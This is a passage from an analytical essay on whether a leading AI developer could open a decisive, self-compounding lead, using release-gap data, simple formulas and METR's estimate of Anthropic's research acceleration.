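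Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's predictions depend on the lead as a share of the takeoff, and neither claimed that a lead of any particular length would be decisive while people still did most of the research. The correction for holding time matters most when a lead is close to the threshold for being decisive. In Bostrom's one-year example, raising an estimate from four months to six changes whether the lead counts as decisive, but raising it from seven to nine does not. In a ten-year takeoff, neither correction would matter much.

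The relevant gap is also the one between the leader and its nearest rival, which is smaller than most published gaps. Open-weight and Chinese developers may be seven months behind the frontier, but OpenAI and Anthropic have competed much more closely. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that in the agent era those two companies together released a model every 51 days on average. Claude Fable 5 beat an OpenAI model by less than a point to take the top score on Epoch AI's index.

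### How to score them

Close releases count against the claim that a project is pulling away, but how strongly depends on what its releases would look like if it were. Suppose a scorer thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing small release gaps if nobody is pulling away and a 20% chance if somebody is. Small gaps then favour "nobody" by 4.5 to 1. Now suppose that a leader pulling away would conceal the fact half the time by keeping its best models internal. The chance of seeing small gaps despite a growing lead rises to

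0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

and the same evidence favours "nobody" by only 1.5 to 1. With even odds beforehand, the scorer's confidence that nobody is pulling away would be 60% instead of 82%. The inputs are invented, but they show that the possibility of concealment can remove most of the value of release dates as evidence.

That discount should shrink over time, because a concealed lead eventually either produces something visible or disappears. A secret lead from 2022, for example, would have become visible by now if it had been decisive. If companies hold models for up to about half a year, releases in December 2026 are good evidence about who was close in mid-2026 but poor evidence about who is close now.

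Some hidden leads were large and still didn't last. After correction, OpenAI's GPT-4 lead over Anthropic was 12 to 19 months, at least twice the lead in Bostrom's example, and OpenAI lost it. OpenAI also lost its lead over DeepSeek in reasoning training, which was probably about a year. These cases are strong evidence against the simple view that rivals can't catch a company with a year's head start on an important technique.

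Rivals catching up in 2022 and 2023 is weak evidence against Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's prediction of a decisive lead, because AI did little AI research in those years. A one-year lead that was lost then could still be decisive once the leader's models can use the year to improve themselves. This defence is fair, but it also means that a sudden jump before takeoff, such as Mythos Preview's in hacking, can't count as evidence for the prediction.

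The test may already have begun, since OpenAI announced that Astra probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). If OpenAI is right, the test is whether it has pulled away since 3 September. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that it hadn't by mid-October, since Anthropic's model reportedly found an algorithm on the same day. Holding times can't explain the tie because the comparison uses internal dates, but it covers only one problem.

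Outsiders have trouble establishing even the date on which the test should begin. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public report from August with the private version. The public report put the effect of AI on the speed of the company's research below a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just under two but allowed that the true figure might exceed it, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later.

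A scorer should therefore specify in advance the capability, the nearest rival, and how much of the research AI must be doing before the prediction applies. They should also set a waiting period, longer than the plausible holding time, before counting close releases as evidence that the leader failed to pull away. Without these rules, a Hanson supporter could count every close release since 2023 as a success, and a Yudkowsky supporter could dismiss all of them.

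### Whether private use makes a lead grow

A model kept internal can conceal a lead, and it can also lengthen that lead by speeding up its developer's research while rivals have only older models. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming agent Codex, made a similar claim two days after Astra's release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Sottiaux as calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders lacked it. Sottiaux added that OpenAI's productivity had jumped so much that it brought some plans forward by six months and would ship them at its developer conference instead of in mid-2027.

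A six-month change of plan isn't a six-month increase in OpenAI's lead. While rivals lack the model, private use adds

added lead = (relative speed − 1) × holding time

where relative speed is the developer's pace with the model divided by its rivals' pace without it. The evidence shows that OpenAI had Astra for at least 33 days before release. To gain six months in that time, it would have had to work 6.5 times as fast as its rivals. If it had the model for three months, it would still have needed to be three times as fast.

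Neither speed is likely for OpenAI's research as a whole. Sottiaux was talking about some plans, presumably the ones that had moved most, and products that are mainly software should benefit more than large training runs. OpenAI also had to finish the work after 3 September, when customers, including rivals, were getting Astra too. The post is good evidence that private access was valuable, though it comes from an executive whose team sells the product.

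Liberty also reports figures from OpenAI's account of its own research. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Liberty points out that the agents don't make research 3.1 times as fast, because automating one part of the work leaves people waiting for another.

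#### When a lead compounds

Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it diffuses, and a small formula makes the question precise. Suppose that each time the leader releases a model, rivals recover a fraction f of its lead, and that private use of the next model adds a fraction c of the lead. Then

next lead = lead × (1 − f + c)

If rivals recover half the lead in each generation and private use adds a fifth, a six-month lead falls to 4.2 months after one generation and 2.9 after two. If private use adds three-fifths instead, the lead grows to 6.6 months and then 7.3. The lead compounds only when the fraction that private use adds (c) is greater than the fraction that rivals recover (f).

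Private use may instead add a fixed amount to the lead, because the benefit depends on having a better model, not on how much better it is. If each generation adds one month and a company loses half its existing lead, the lead settles at two months whatever its starting length. An advantage can therefore renew itself with every model, as Liberty suggests, without growing. A runaway lead requires that a company gain more from its private models the further ahead it is.

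A leader has some control over both fractions. Keeping a model internal for longer raises c and also lowers f, since rivals can't distil the model or use it in their own research. But the leader can't sell the model during that time, and rivals can still use their own unreleased models. Liberty adds that a company which has learned to organise thousands of agents may gain more from a slightly weaker private model than a slower organisation gains from a better one.

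#### METR's measurement of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether private models speed up their developer's work. METR staff worked with the company's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, they found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

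Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Those models may not all be dated by the same rule, though. According to Brinsa, METR placed an unreleased model on its timeline by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which is sensible but is an internal deployment date. If the released models are placed by release date, the newest models appear earlier than they would under that rule, and progress looks faster. For example, if progress that would have taken two years at the old pace takes 14 months, the new pace is 1.7 times the old one, and if it takes 12 months, the pace has doubled. A two-month difference in dating could therefore produce a change of about the size Mowshowitz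 describes, but it wouldn't by itself account for a pace of 1.7.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on other choices in the analysis, by Lorica's account, and including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may reflect measurement problems rather than Anthropic pulling away from slower rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also relied on Anthropic's own test results, because it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

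Both sides had reasons to want a credible result. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR takes no payment for its work. Investors may like to hear that Anthropic is speeding up, but the finding also supports its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that it thinks its rivals don't yet know some of what METR saw.

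Doubling Anthropic's pace would lengthen its lead only if its rivals sped up less. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival, measured in progress at the old pace. If Anthropic now makes two months of such progress in each calendar month and the rival makes 1.4, then after a year the lead is

3 + 12 × (2 − 1.4) = 10.2 months of old-pace progress

The rival would need about seven calendar months to cover that distance, up from about two at the start. If the rival doubled its pace too, the distance would stay at three months of old-pace progress, but the rival could cover it in six weeks, so Anthropic's lead in calendar time would halve.

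A short takeoff would make even those six weeks more important. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. On a timetable like Bostrom's, a lead of several months could then be decisive, even though GPT-4's longer lead was not. This depends on extending a trend that is uncertain by a factor of two, so it is a reason to keep measuring leads closely, but not yet to expect one to become permanent.

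#### What researchers expected companies to do

Private use can compound for long only if companies keep their best research models internal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that could substantially speed up AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. By a separate count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

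The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Researchers in 10 interviews mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling the same computing to customers would be a waste. Those who expected releases mostly gave financial reasons. A startup founder argued that companies must keep raising billions of dollars and need growing revenue to show investors, so holding a model back is expensive.

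The sample is small and probably unusually interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on self-improving AI, and asked early participants to recommend others. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. They didn't choose participants to represent the whole field, so the reasons participants gave are more informative than the percentages.

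One participant described a compromise that would be especially hard to detect from outside. A company could train a large model, keep it for internal use, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. A release gap would then compare the rival's best model with the leader's second best.

By autumn 2026, companies had done some of what each group expected. OpenAI began selling Astra within weeks of its first documented internal use, despite the advantage Sottiaux described, while Anthropic kept Model 2 for its own staff.
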